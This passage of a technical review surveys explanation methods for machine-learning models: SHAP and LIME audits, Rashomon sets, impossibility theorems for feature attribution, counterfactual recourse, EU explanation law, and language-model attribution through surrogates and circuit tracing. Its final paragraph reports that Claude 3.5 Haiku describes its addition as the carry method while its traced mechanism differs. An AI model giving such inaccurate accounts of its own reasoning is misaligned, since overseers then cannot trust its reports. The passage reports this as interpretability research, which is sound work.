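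They then explained this model with KernelSHAP and LIME and compared the resulting rankings with the model's own feature importances, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. KernelSHAP scored 0.724 with 25 explained samples and 0.870 with 500. LIME stayed near 0.63 at every sample size, so it ordered about 81% of feature pairs correctly.

KernelSHAP improved with more samples, which suggests that much of its initial error came from using too few. LIME did not improve, as one would expect if it was estimating a different quantity. Bin Tareaf and colleagues say that LIME misidentified roughly half of the ten strongest features, but the Jaccard index they report, 0.45, corresponds to LIME getting about six of the ten right. The index is the number of features the two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one list.

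The comparison also depends on the readable model's built-in importance measure. Another reasonable measure could rank the same features differently, especially where they interact. The audit therefore shows that LIME recovers this particular ranking poorly, but not that its individual explanations are wrong.

### Equally good models that disagree

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also ran TreeSHAP on a boosted-tree model made with XGBoost. Even with 10,000 samples, TreeSHAP's ranking had a correlation of 0.884 with the readable model's importances. This gap is harder to interpret because the two models are different, so TreeSHAP could describe the boosted trees perfectly and still not match the readable model.

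When two methods disagree about one model, the analyst can often resolve the conflict by stating the question precisely. A different response is needed when one method gives different results for two equally accurate models, because both results may be correct answers to the same question, each about its own model.

Formally, the Rashomon set contains all the models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose loss $L$ is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best:

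$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \Big\{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \leq \min_{f' \in \mathcal{F}} L(f') + \varepsilon\Big\}.$$

For example, if $b$ always equals $a$, the models $a$, $b$ and $2a - b$ fit the data equally well and so belong to the same Rashomon set, but their interventional Shapley scores differ.

Similarly accurate models can also differ in their predictions. On the main feature set in the cardiovascular audit, all ten models had an AUC between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The tree-based models' predictions correlated at about 0.99 with the readable model's. For two tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained to make predictions from new tables, the correlation was only 0.83.

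### Why no ranking can satisfy every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, give a short proof of what this means for rankings of features. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its average absolute SHAP score. They consider three properties:

- **Faithful:** if $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$, the ranking places $j$ above $k$.
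- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model in the set.
- **Complete:** for any two features, the ranking places one above the other. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the prediction, the usual meaning of completeness.

Suppose two correlated features can swap order, so that $j$ is more important in model $f$ and $k$ is more important in model $f'$. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it also places $j$ above $k$ for $f'$, so it isn't faithful to $f'$. Placing $k$ above $j$ produces the same contradiction with $f$, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

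Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning, but the result's practical importance depends on how often features actually swap ranks. Correlated features don't always swap. In a set of Lending Club loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never swapped, because age was about three times as important. Swaps also require some variation in training. With XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns turned off, 50 runs with different random seeds gave identical rankings.

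The preprint estimates how common swaps are using 20 XGBoost models trained on each of 77 public datasets, with only the random seed changed. In 52 datasets, or 68%, at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 swapped order in more than 10% of the models. This does not show that the most important feature changed in 68% of datasets, as the preprint's introduction says, because a dataset counts even if the only swap is between two minor features. Datasets with many features have more pairs that could swap, which helps explain why the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

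Some swaps do change which feature ranks first. In a simulation of loan decisions with five correlated income features, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models the lender used for 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants. The simulation was designed to contain closely related features, so it illustrates the harm but doesn't estimate how often it occurs among real lenders.

To address this, they train many models, average each feature's absolute SHAP scores across them and report a tie when the difference between two features' averages is too small to trust. In the example where $b$ always equals $a$, averaging the interventional scores of the models $a$ and $b$ at $(1, 1)$ gives each feature 0.5. Either model alone has the same observational Shapley scores, so here averaging over models has the same effect as sharing credit between correlated features.

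The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. If the average difference in importance is $\Delta$ and its standard deviation from one model to another is $\sigma$, keeping the chance of a wrong order to 5% takes about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. On a German credit dataset, averaging 25 models reduced one pair's rate of swapping from 40% to 0%. For two closely related measurements of breast tumours, the rate was still 30% with 25 models, and the formula gives about 120. If two features are exactly equal in importance, no number of models will establish an order, and a tie is the correct result.

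An averaged ranking is incomplete because it allows ties, and it describes a group of models rather than any one of them. A feature that decided one model's rejection of an applicant may be tied or low in a ranking averaged over 25 models. For a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own scores alongside the average, with a warning that retraining could change the order of those scores.

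## What can be concluded from an explanation

An explanation establishes a claim about a model only if the claim is true of every model that could have produced that explanation. In the small model, for example, $a$ has a Shapley score of +0.25, although a slight increase in $a$ lowers the output. A positive score therefore can't establish that raising a feature raises the output. Someone who already knows that the model is linear has far fewer models to rule out. Researchers have proved that when nothing else is known about a complex model, common explanations support very few claims about how it treats other inputs.

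### Does the output rise, fall or stay the same?

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attribution can show how a model's output responds when one feature changes near a given input and the others stay fixed. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether more savings would raise her score, or a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted risk of disease, which it shouldn't. People already use attributions to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival results.

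They treat the question as a hypothesis test. Suppose the two possibilities are that the applicant's score rises with her savings and that it falls. She adopts a rule for choosing between them from the attribution, such as answering "rises" whenever the attribution is positive. The rule's specificity is its chance of answering "rises" when that is true, and its sensitivity is its chance of answering "falls" when that is true. Because she doesn't know which model the bank uses, each figure refers to the model on which the rule does worst:

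$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \text{ rises}} \Pr[\text{answer "rises"}], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \text{ falls}} \Pr[\text{answer "falls"}].$$

The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value over all such models. A perfect rule scores 1 on both measures. Always answering "rises" scores 1 and 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 and 0.5. Any rule that ignores the attribution has a total of exactly 1, so a useful rule must have a higher total. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that with a complete and linear attribution method, no rule can:

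$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \leq 1.$$

Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for observational SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take values outside the neighbourhood, and the baseline must include some of those values. If the baseline is the training data, a single record outside the neighbourhood is enough. Second, the possible models must include some that behave in each of the two ways near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Large enough neural networks can represent such functions if they are built from ReLU units, a common type that outputs 0 for negative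 inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Linear models don't satisfy the second assumption, and for them an attribution can reveal the direction of the effect.

### How distant inputs change the attribution

A one-feature example shows how the proof works. Suppose a bank's score depends only on savings, which are spread evenly between \$0 and \$20,000 in the baseline population. An applicant has \$4,000 in savings and a score of 50. Because savings is the only feature, completeness means that its attribution equals her score minus the average score.

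Two models might both give a score of 40 to everyone with savings below \$3,000 or above \$5,000. Between those limits, the first model adds one point for each extra \$1,000 and the second subtracts one. In both models, the tenth of the population between the limits has an average score of 50, so the overall average is 41 and the applicant, who scores 50, has an attribution of +9. Saving a little more would raise her score under the first model and lower it under the second. If both models gave everyone outside the limits 60 instead of 40, the average would be 59 and her attribution −9, but small changes in her savings would still affect her score under each model as before.

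Bilodeau and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, they can construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen number as its attribution. The model follows a straight line outside the neighbourhood, and they adjust the line's slope until the average output has the required value. They then take two models with the same attribution, one rising near the input and one falling. A rule that uses only the attribution must return "rises" with the same probability $q$ for both, so it is right with probability $q$ on the rising model and $1-q$ on the falling one. Its specificity and sensitivity therefore can't total more than 1.

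Any method of briefly summarizing complex models will give some pairs of different models the same summary. The proof shows that some of these pairs differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about.

The gradient avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on distant inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can reveal whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. But how small depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient alone.

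### Average models and trained networks

The theorem considers the worst possible model, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this limitation first with an average-case result. They explain the prediction at $x = 1$ for models $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the SHAP attribution has the opposite sign to the slope at that point for between a quarter and half of the models.

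For example, let $n = 2$ and let the baseline have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. The slope at $x = 1$ is $2a - 1$ and the attribution is $0.4a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time, so someone who guessed the slope's sign from the attribution would be wrong that often. Someone who always answered "falls" would be wrong about 31% of the time, so the attribution is almost useless here.

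Their second answer is an experiment on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the ages of abalone, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test inputs. To find the true answers, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the network's outputs. They then tested whether attributions could predict if increasing the feature gave a higher average output than decreasing it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

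SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, perhaps because the networks had learned fairly simple functions. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing. The version of LIME in this experiment fitted a line to small random changes around the input, so its better results don't carry over to LIME's default software for tabular data, which samples much more widely.

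The results for SHAP are partly due to how the experiment used the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted the direction of a feature's effect by comparing its score with a threshold. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its slope multiplied by its distance from the mean, so an applicant with below-average savings gets a negative score for savings when saving more would help her. If the feature values are spread evenly around the mean, this rule does no better than guessing on linear models, even though dividing the score by the distance gives the slope, and so the direction of the effect.

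The same problem probably explains why integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros, which was the mean of each feature in the tables, than with a baseline of each feature's minimum value. No feature value is below its minimum, so the difference between the value and that baseline is never negative and can't reverse the sign. The experiment is good evidence against reading the sign of a SHAP score as a direction, but it doesn't show that a more careful rule would also fail on ordinary networks. The theorem covers careful rules as well, but only in the worst case.

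### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can answer these questions without an attribution. A single run shows whether the bank would accept the applicant if she had \$14,000 in savings and everything else were unchanged. An individual conditional expectation curve for her application shows the model's output over a grid of savings levels.

A question about every value in a range also requires some limit on how fast the output can change, since otherwise it could change briefly between two tested values. Let $L$ be the steepest possible slope, $\delta$ the width of the range and $\varepsilon$ the smallest change in output that matters. If the analyst tests $n$ random values, Bilodeau and colleagues put the chance of detecting such a change at no less than

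$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

With a slope of at most 1, a range of 0.05 and a smallest relevant change of 0.01, this gives a 92% chance after five runs. For ten features that vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, reaching a 90% chance is estimated to take about 20,000 runs.

These numbers are too low for some models, because the formula assumes that the region where the output changes lies entirely within the tested range. If the change occurs only at the end of the range, up to half of that region lies outside the range. Reaching 90% would then take 11 runs for one feature and about 22 million for ten. Direct querying therefore takes few runs for one feature or one specific alternative, but a very large number for every combination of many features. It also requires access to the model, which the bank has and the applicant usually doesn't.

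### How many models an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a specific question and a specific type of attribution. Günther and colleagues ask more generally whether an explanation reveals anything about a model's outputs for other inputs. They imagine an analyst who starts with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models she considers possible, such as all decision trees. When she learns the prediction for the input $x_0$, she can narrow $\mathcal{F}$ to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the models that make the same prediction. When she also learns the explanation, she can narrow it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the models that also have the same explanation at $x_0$.

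Ruling out some models isn't enough to make an explanation useful. The gradient of a decision tree is 0 at almost every input, for instance, so learning that it is 0 at $x_0$ only rules out trees with a threshold exactly there. Günther and colleagues therefore compare the two sets by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. To compute it, pick $n$ inputs at random, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the function whose outputs match these meaningless labels best. The complexity is the average quality of the match over many repetitions:

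$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{s_1\, g(x_1) + \cdots + s_n\, g(x_n)}{n}\Big],$$

where $s_i$ is the label of input $x_i$ and $\sup$ means the highest value over all functions $g$ in the set. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match every possible labelling has a complexity of 1, and a set with only one function has a complexity of 0. An explanation is informative if

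$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}).$$

For linear models, the gradient is as informative as possible, because the gradient and prediction at one input determine the whole function. But a nearly linear model may contain tiny ripples that greatly change its slope. The function $x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, yet its slope varies between −9 and 11. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is uninformative for such functions, since it may reflect only the ripple at that input.

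They prove similar results for other explanations, including counterfactual explanations, which give another input that gets a different decision. The table lists some of the classes they consider.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Limits on its slopes and curvature |
| Interventional SHAP | Any decision tree | The tree's maximum depth |
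| Anchor with some exceptions | Any decision tree | The tree's maximum depth |
| Counterfactual | Any decision tree or continuous function | The tree's maximum depth, or a limit on the function's slopes and its output at the counterfactual |

The negative results all rest on changing a function that matches the random labels so that it has the required explanation and still matches the labels. For the gradient, changing the function very close to $x_0$ is enough. SHAP is harder to reproduce because it depends on outputs far from $x_0$, but it depends only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep tree can give each labelled input a leaf so small that it contains no input sharing a feature value with $x_0$.

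The argument for SHAP also holds when the model is a sum of one-feature trees. The scores then give the height of each feature's curve at $x_0$, up to a constant, but not its height anywhere else.

### Restoring the missing information

A limit on curvature makes the gradient useful because it prevents the slope from changing too quickly. Suppose the bank's score rises by 3 points per \$1,000 at the applicant's current savings, and the bank guarantees that this slope changes by at most 0.5 for each further \$1,000. Saving \$4,000 more must then raise her score by at least

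$$3 \times 4 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 4^2 = 8$$

points. If the slope could change by 2 per \$1,000 instead, the same calculation would give −4, and the gradient could no longer guarantee any increase.

The provider can supply a stronger explanation instead of a limit on the whole model. An anchor without exceptions is informative for trees of any depth because it determines the decision throughout the region its rule covers. A counterfactual is informative for these trees too if the provider guarantees that it is the nearest input with a different decision, because every input closer to $x_0$ must then get the same decision as $x_0$. Existing software usually searches for some nearby counterfactual and can't guarantee that it is the nearest. If the model's slopes have a known limit, a gradient is also informative when the provider guarantees that it changes slowly within a stated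 distance of $x_0$.

Günther and colleagues conclude that without such additions, nobody can deduce any "tangible information" from current local explanations of complex models. This goes too far, because their definition excludes some facts people can use. If we learn from an anchor that the bank rejects 95% of the applicants the anchor covers, we know that a randomly chosen one has a 95% chance of rejection, however deep the bank's tree is. We can also calculate the model's average output by subtracting the sum of the SHAP scores from the prediction. The definition counts neither fact as informative for deep trees, because such a tree could still produce any pattern of decisions on a finite sample of other inputs.

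The definition also counts an explanation as "informative" if it reduces complexity by any amount, however small, so an informative explanation may still be of little practical use. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet measure how much information an explanation provides.

One objection is that a local explanation is only supposed to give the reason for one decision, not to describe the rest of the model. They answer that the methods run the model on other inputs, so the explanation depends on its behaviour there, and that it is hard to judge a method if every explanation stands alone. The applicant's situation supports their answer, since any advice about what to change concerns an input other than her own. They add that their results hold even when the provider is honest and computes every explanation perfectly. They also claim that collecting more explanations doesn't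 help if each is uninformative by itself. This would matter to auditors, but they don't prove it in the main text.

How much these results matter in practice depends on what is known about real models. Günther and colleagues cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature, which show that a complex task doesn't always require a function that changes abruptly. A developer could train a smoother model and publish a limit on its curvature. But an outsider who receives only an explanation can't tell whether the model is smooth.

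### A refused loan applicant

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to an invented applicant. She is 32, earns \$50,000 a year and has \$4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and gives her a counterfactual explanation, advising her to raise her balance to \$14,000. She decides to increase her income to \$55,000, save \$5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

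The bank's explanation shows only that its model would accept a 32-year-old with an income of \$50,000 and a balance of \$14,000. By the time she reapplies, her age and income will have changed. She assumes that these changes won't undo the effect of her savings, and that a balance above \$14,000 would be as good as exactly \$14,000. She may also assume that the bank gives similar applicants similar advice. All three assumptions can fail if the bank uses a random forest, because its many thresholds can create small pockets of acceptance and refusal.

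SHAP scores would not solve her problem. A negative SHAP score for her balance would mean only that the balance lowered the model's output relative to the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that, if the bank could be using any sufficiently flexible model, she can't infer from the SHAP score whether a higher balance would help. The bank could find out by running the model on the application she plans to submit in two years, but it would also have to promise not to change the model before then.

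Günther and colleagues propose that banks attach an explanation card to their advice, stating when it holds. Their example comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It guarantees that the advice also holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that housing and other loans make no difference. It also warns that a new job or a change in the number of dependants may alter the decision.

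With such a card, the bank is responsible for working out what the applicant can conclude. The conditions are easy to find in a single tree, because each branch lists the values that lead to its decision. For a large forest, the region where the advice holds may be harder to compute and too small to help anyone, but if the card showed this, the applicant would at least know not to rely on the advice.

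### Advice that has to jump

The applicant's expectation that similar people get similar advice can conflict with her need for advice that works. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, define both requirements mathematically. An attribution method provides recourse if its attributions point in a direction that leads to a sufficient improvement whenever a person can achieve one through changes within her reach. It is robust if its attributions change continuously with the input, so that a tiny difference between two people never causes a jump in the explanation. They prove that, under mild conditions, for any measure of improvement based on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust.

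The function $x^2$ shows the conflict. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move $x$ by at most 2. Moving left works from any starting point up to 0.75, where a move to −1.25 raises the output from 0.5625 to 1.5625. By symmetry, moving right works from any starting point of at least −0.75. Only moving left works below −0.75 and only moving right works above 0.75, so the attribution must be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it changes continuously, it must equal 0 somewhere in between, where either direction would work but an attribution of 0 indicates neither.

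Fokkema and colleagues found the same problem in a program that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If the two are equally bright, the user could get the picture accepted by making the background either lighter or darker. For one such rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave every pixel a score of 0. SHAP and LIME also produced flat maps, so the user could not learn from any of these methods what to change.

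A counterfactual explanation that gives the nearest acceptable input always provides recourse, but it may not be robust. Suppose a loan applicant could get approved either by saving more or by borrowing less. A slight change in her circumstances can change which option is closer to her current application, and therefore which one the bank recommends. Two almost identical applicants could receive completely different advice, although both pieces of advice would work.

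The conflict disappears if every application has a unique nearest acceptable one. This is true of linear models, and of any continuous model whose acceptable inputs form a convex region, meaning that every mixture of two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. Most models in use are not that simple. Fokkema and colleagues say recourse should take priority over robustness, and suggest giving people several options, or even all of them. A list with both options would be more useful to the applicant than a compromise between them, and it would change less abruptly than a single recommendation.

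Their result is narrower than Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because the conflict arises only where the right advice changes direction. SHAP, by contrast, can be misleading at any input because of the model's outputs at distant inputs.

### The legal duty to explain

European law gives some people in the applicant's position a right to an explanation, but it doesn't prescribe a method. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 or later, so Article 86 may have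 little effect before then. Data protection law already applies. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, the court held, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company can work this out by running its model on altered data. Günther and colleagues doubt that current local explanations could satisfy Article 86 without further information. That is a technical judgement, not a legal one, but a SHAP score alone would not tell a customer how different data would have changed her result.

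## Language models, and surrogates built inside the network

A credit model takes a fixed list of features and returns one number, whereas a language model takes a prompt of any length and generates its response one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. To apply LIME or Shapley values to a language model, an analyst must first decide what counts as a feature, what it means to remove one, and how to turn the response into a number.

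### Prompts in, text out

The features can be tokens, words, sentences or whole worked examples within the prompt. Smaller features give more detail but many more combinations. A prompt of 15 sentences has 32,768 subsets of sentences, while one of 300 words has about $10^{90}$ subsets of words. In "the film was not bad", "not" reverses the effect of "bad", so a list of word scores has to split their interaction between the two words. Scoring whole sentences avoids this but doesn't show which words mattered.

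Deleting different words can test the model in different ways, because deleting "not" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "film" leaves an ungrammatical one. Removing text also may not remove its information. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) had models write short biographies from lists of facts. They note that models can still produce plausible text without the relevant facts by drawing on what they learned in training. A fact can therefore get a low score because the model had already learned it.

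If the model only answers "positive" or "negative", the analyst can score the answer directly. For free text, she might use a second network to measure how similar the new response is to the original, or to judge whether it implies a particular sentence of the original. If the provider reveals token probabilities, she could also use the probability the model assigns to the original wording. These scores can disagree. If a response loses the word "not", it may still score as similar to the original even though it now implies the opposite.

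Attributions also depend on which aspect of the output is being explained. Rezaee and colleagues tested a prompt that asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and ended with "Explain like I'm five". For one sentence of the reply, their method assigned 82% of the credit to the final instruction. When they asked a GPT-4o model to score the same prompt, it assigned 70% to the question and none to the instruction. Each result is reasonable for a different aspect of the sentence, since the question accounts for the reply's subject and the instruction for its childlike style.

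### Explaining GPT-4o by running a smaller model

LIME and KernelSHAP typically need about 1,000 altered prompts for one explanation. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) calculate that explaining the responses of GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model of 2024, to 50 prompts would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100. They propose running the altered prompts through a cheaper model and using the resulting explanations for GPT-4o.

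They first check the cheaper model in two ways. They compute explanations from both models on up to 50 prompts for a given task and test whether the cheaper model's reach at least 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's. Then, for each new prompt, they check whether the two models give the same answer. If the answers differ, they go back to querying GPT-4o.

Fidelity here is the share of altered prompts on which the explanation's linear formula predicts GPT-4o's answer. On six datasets of sentiment, multiple-choice and open questions, explanations computed on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, reached over 90% of the fidelity of those computed on GPT-4o. The reported cost saving was 88%, though it varied by task. With the cheapest suitable model on a paid service, LIME cost about a tenth as much for sentiment and about a fifth as much for multiple-choice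 questions.

A relative fidelity of 90% can be easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose GPT-4o gives its original answer on 80% of the altered prompts, and its own explanation predicts 88% of the answers correctly. A formula that always predicts the original answer would be right 80% of the time, giving it a relative fidelity of 91% (80/88) without any information about the words. The fidelity figures would be more convincing alongside this baseline.

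Practical tests provide better evidence that the transferred scores contain useful information. Liu and colleagues used them to remove unhelpful worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its original performance. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, they could remove 70% of the examples using the transferred scores, compared with 76% using GPT-4o's own scores and 59% at random. They also planted misleading examples in prompts for sentiment classification. Removing examples with negative scores gave GPT-4o an accuracy of 94.0% with the transferred scores and 94.2% with its own, compared with 87.1% after random removal.

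The success of these transfers limits what the explanations can show about mechanism. Qwen's explanation was computed without observing GPT-4o's internal steps, so it would have been the same if GPT-4o reached its answers by a different method. It works because the two models respond similarly to changes in the prompt. They may also compute their answers in similar ways, but the transfer can't establish that. Someone who knows that "dreadful" makes a review negative could predict some of the same responses.

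Agreement on a few familiar tasks also doesn't guarantee agreement on others. Liu and colleagues expect small models to be worse substitutes on problems that require difficult reasoning. Their method would then query the expensive model more often, which protects fidelity but reduces the savings.

### Sentence scores from a trained surrogate

Rezaee and colleagues train a surrogate in advance so that they don't have to query the language model for each explanation. The surrogate is an energy-based model, a network that gives each pair of prompt and response a number, called the energy, which is low when the two belong together and higher when they don't. They train it by contrasting the language model's real responses with responses from people and other models, and with mismatched pieces of prompts and responses.

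A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that matter for a chosen part of the response. Write $E$ for the energy, $y$ for the chosen part, $x_S$ for the selected sentences and $x_{\bar S}$ for the rest. The network minimises

$$E(x_S, y) - E(x_{\bar S}, y) + \lambda\,|S|,$$

so the selected sentences should fit the response well, the others should fit it badly, and the selection should be short. During training, the selection consists of weights between 0 and 1, so that the network can improve it gradually.

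To test the selections, they ran the language model once with only the selected sentences and once without them. Each time, another network estimated how strongly the new text implied the chosen sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between the two results is the faithfulness gap, which should be large if the selected sentences influenced the response. For biographies written by two open models, the gaps were:

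| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Matching words in the prompt and response | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| The model's own scores for the prompt | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Random sentences | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The surrogate did slightly worse than LIME on both models, but it needs fewer queries when used on more than 20 prompts. Training it takes 20,000 queries, while LIME needs 1,000 for each prompt. Rezaee and colleagues say their method beats the models' explanations of themselves. The results support this for Llama but not for Gemma, whose own scores had the largest gap in the table.

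The ranking also changes with the measure. When the measure was the new text's similarity to the chosen sentence, simple word matching had a gap of 0.240 for Llama, and the surrogate had a gap of only 0.023. Word matching has an advantage on this task because a biography tends to repeat the facts it was based on. It would help little when a response paraphrases the prompt or reasons from it.

Once trained, the surrogate produces scores without running the language model again. It therefore describes how the model's responses typically relate to its prompts. If the model processed one prompt unusually, the surrogate's scores could reflect this only through the response.

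### Replacing part of the network

Researchers with access to a model's internal values can build a surrogate for its intermediate steps as well as its output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

The models studied are transformers, like most current language models. Transformers alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. A single MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so examining neurons one by one explains little.

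Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network of many more artificial neurons, of which only about a hundred are active at each token. These replacement neurons often respond to something recognisable, such as references to Texas. Each reads the network's internal state at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $y^\ell$ is the original MLP's output at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the transcoder's version, training minimises

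$$\sum_{\ell} \big\|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\big\|^2 + \text{a penalty for active neurons}.$$

Like a global surrogate for tabular data, this balances fidelity against simplicity, but its targets are the outputs of every MLP rather than the final predictions. The attention layers stay unchanged.

The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model had 10 million neurons and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases, using only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Small errors in one layer also change the inputs to later layers, where the errors can grow.

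To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They measure the transcoder's error at each layer and position and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their values for that prompt. Attention patterns determine how much each position takes from the others. The resulting model reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly.

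The small model $f(a,b) = 2a + 6ab$ shows why an exact match is weak evidence that a copy works the same way as the model. At $a = 0.5$, $b = -0.5$, the copy $2a$ gives 1 and the model gives −0.5, so adding a constant error term of −1.5 to the copy makes them equal. Any copy, however bad, would match at that point after a correction like this. But if $b$ changes to 0.5, the corrected copy still gives −0.5, while the model gives 2.5. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that the match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, and compare it with an approximation accurate only near one point.

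### Tracing the steps

Once the attention patterns are fixed, one replacement neuron's influence on another is the first neuron's activation multiplied by a constant weight. Ameisen and colleagues draw these influences as an attribution graph, which runs from the prompt's tokens through the active neurons to the output. The influences on a neuron add up exactly to its input, so the graph has a form of completeness at every step. The graph also shows the error terms as separate points with nothing leading into them, so readers can see how much the replacement leaves unexplained.

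The full graph can have millions of connections. Removing the least influential parts typically leaves a tenth of the points and about 80% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so the researchers group related neurons by hand and label each group.

Fixing the attention patterns can also hide interactions. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect the word mainly affected where the model attended, which the graph leaves out. Similarly, if we write the small model as $a(2+6b)$ and hold the bracket fixed at −1, the entire output of −0.5 is credited to $a$, although $b$ determined the value of the bracket.

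Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a replacement with 30 million neurons. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". A word-level attribution might give high scores to "capital" and "Dallas", but those scores would fit both a memorised answer and one that the model worked out by first identifying Texas.

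The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct path. To check it, Lindsey and colleagues changed the corresponding activity in the original model, Claude. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group and led the model to name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity from a prompt about Oakland, California, the model answered "Sacramento". Because the prompt stayed the same, these results are strong evidence that an intermediate representation of the state affects Claude's answer.

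Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those graphs capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. Because the experiments hold earlier layers fixed, some of their agreement with the graphs is guaranteed, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the original model's output.

### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

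Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. One path estimates the sum, while another determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

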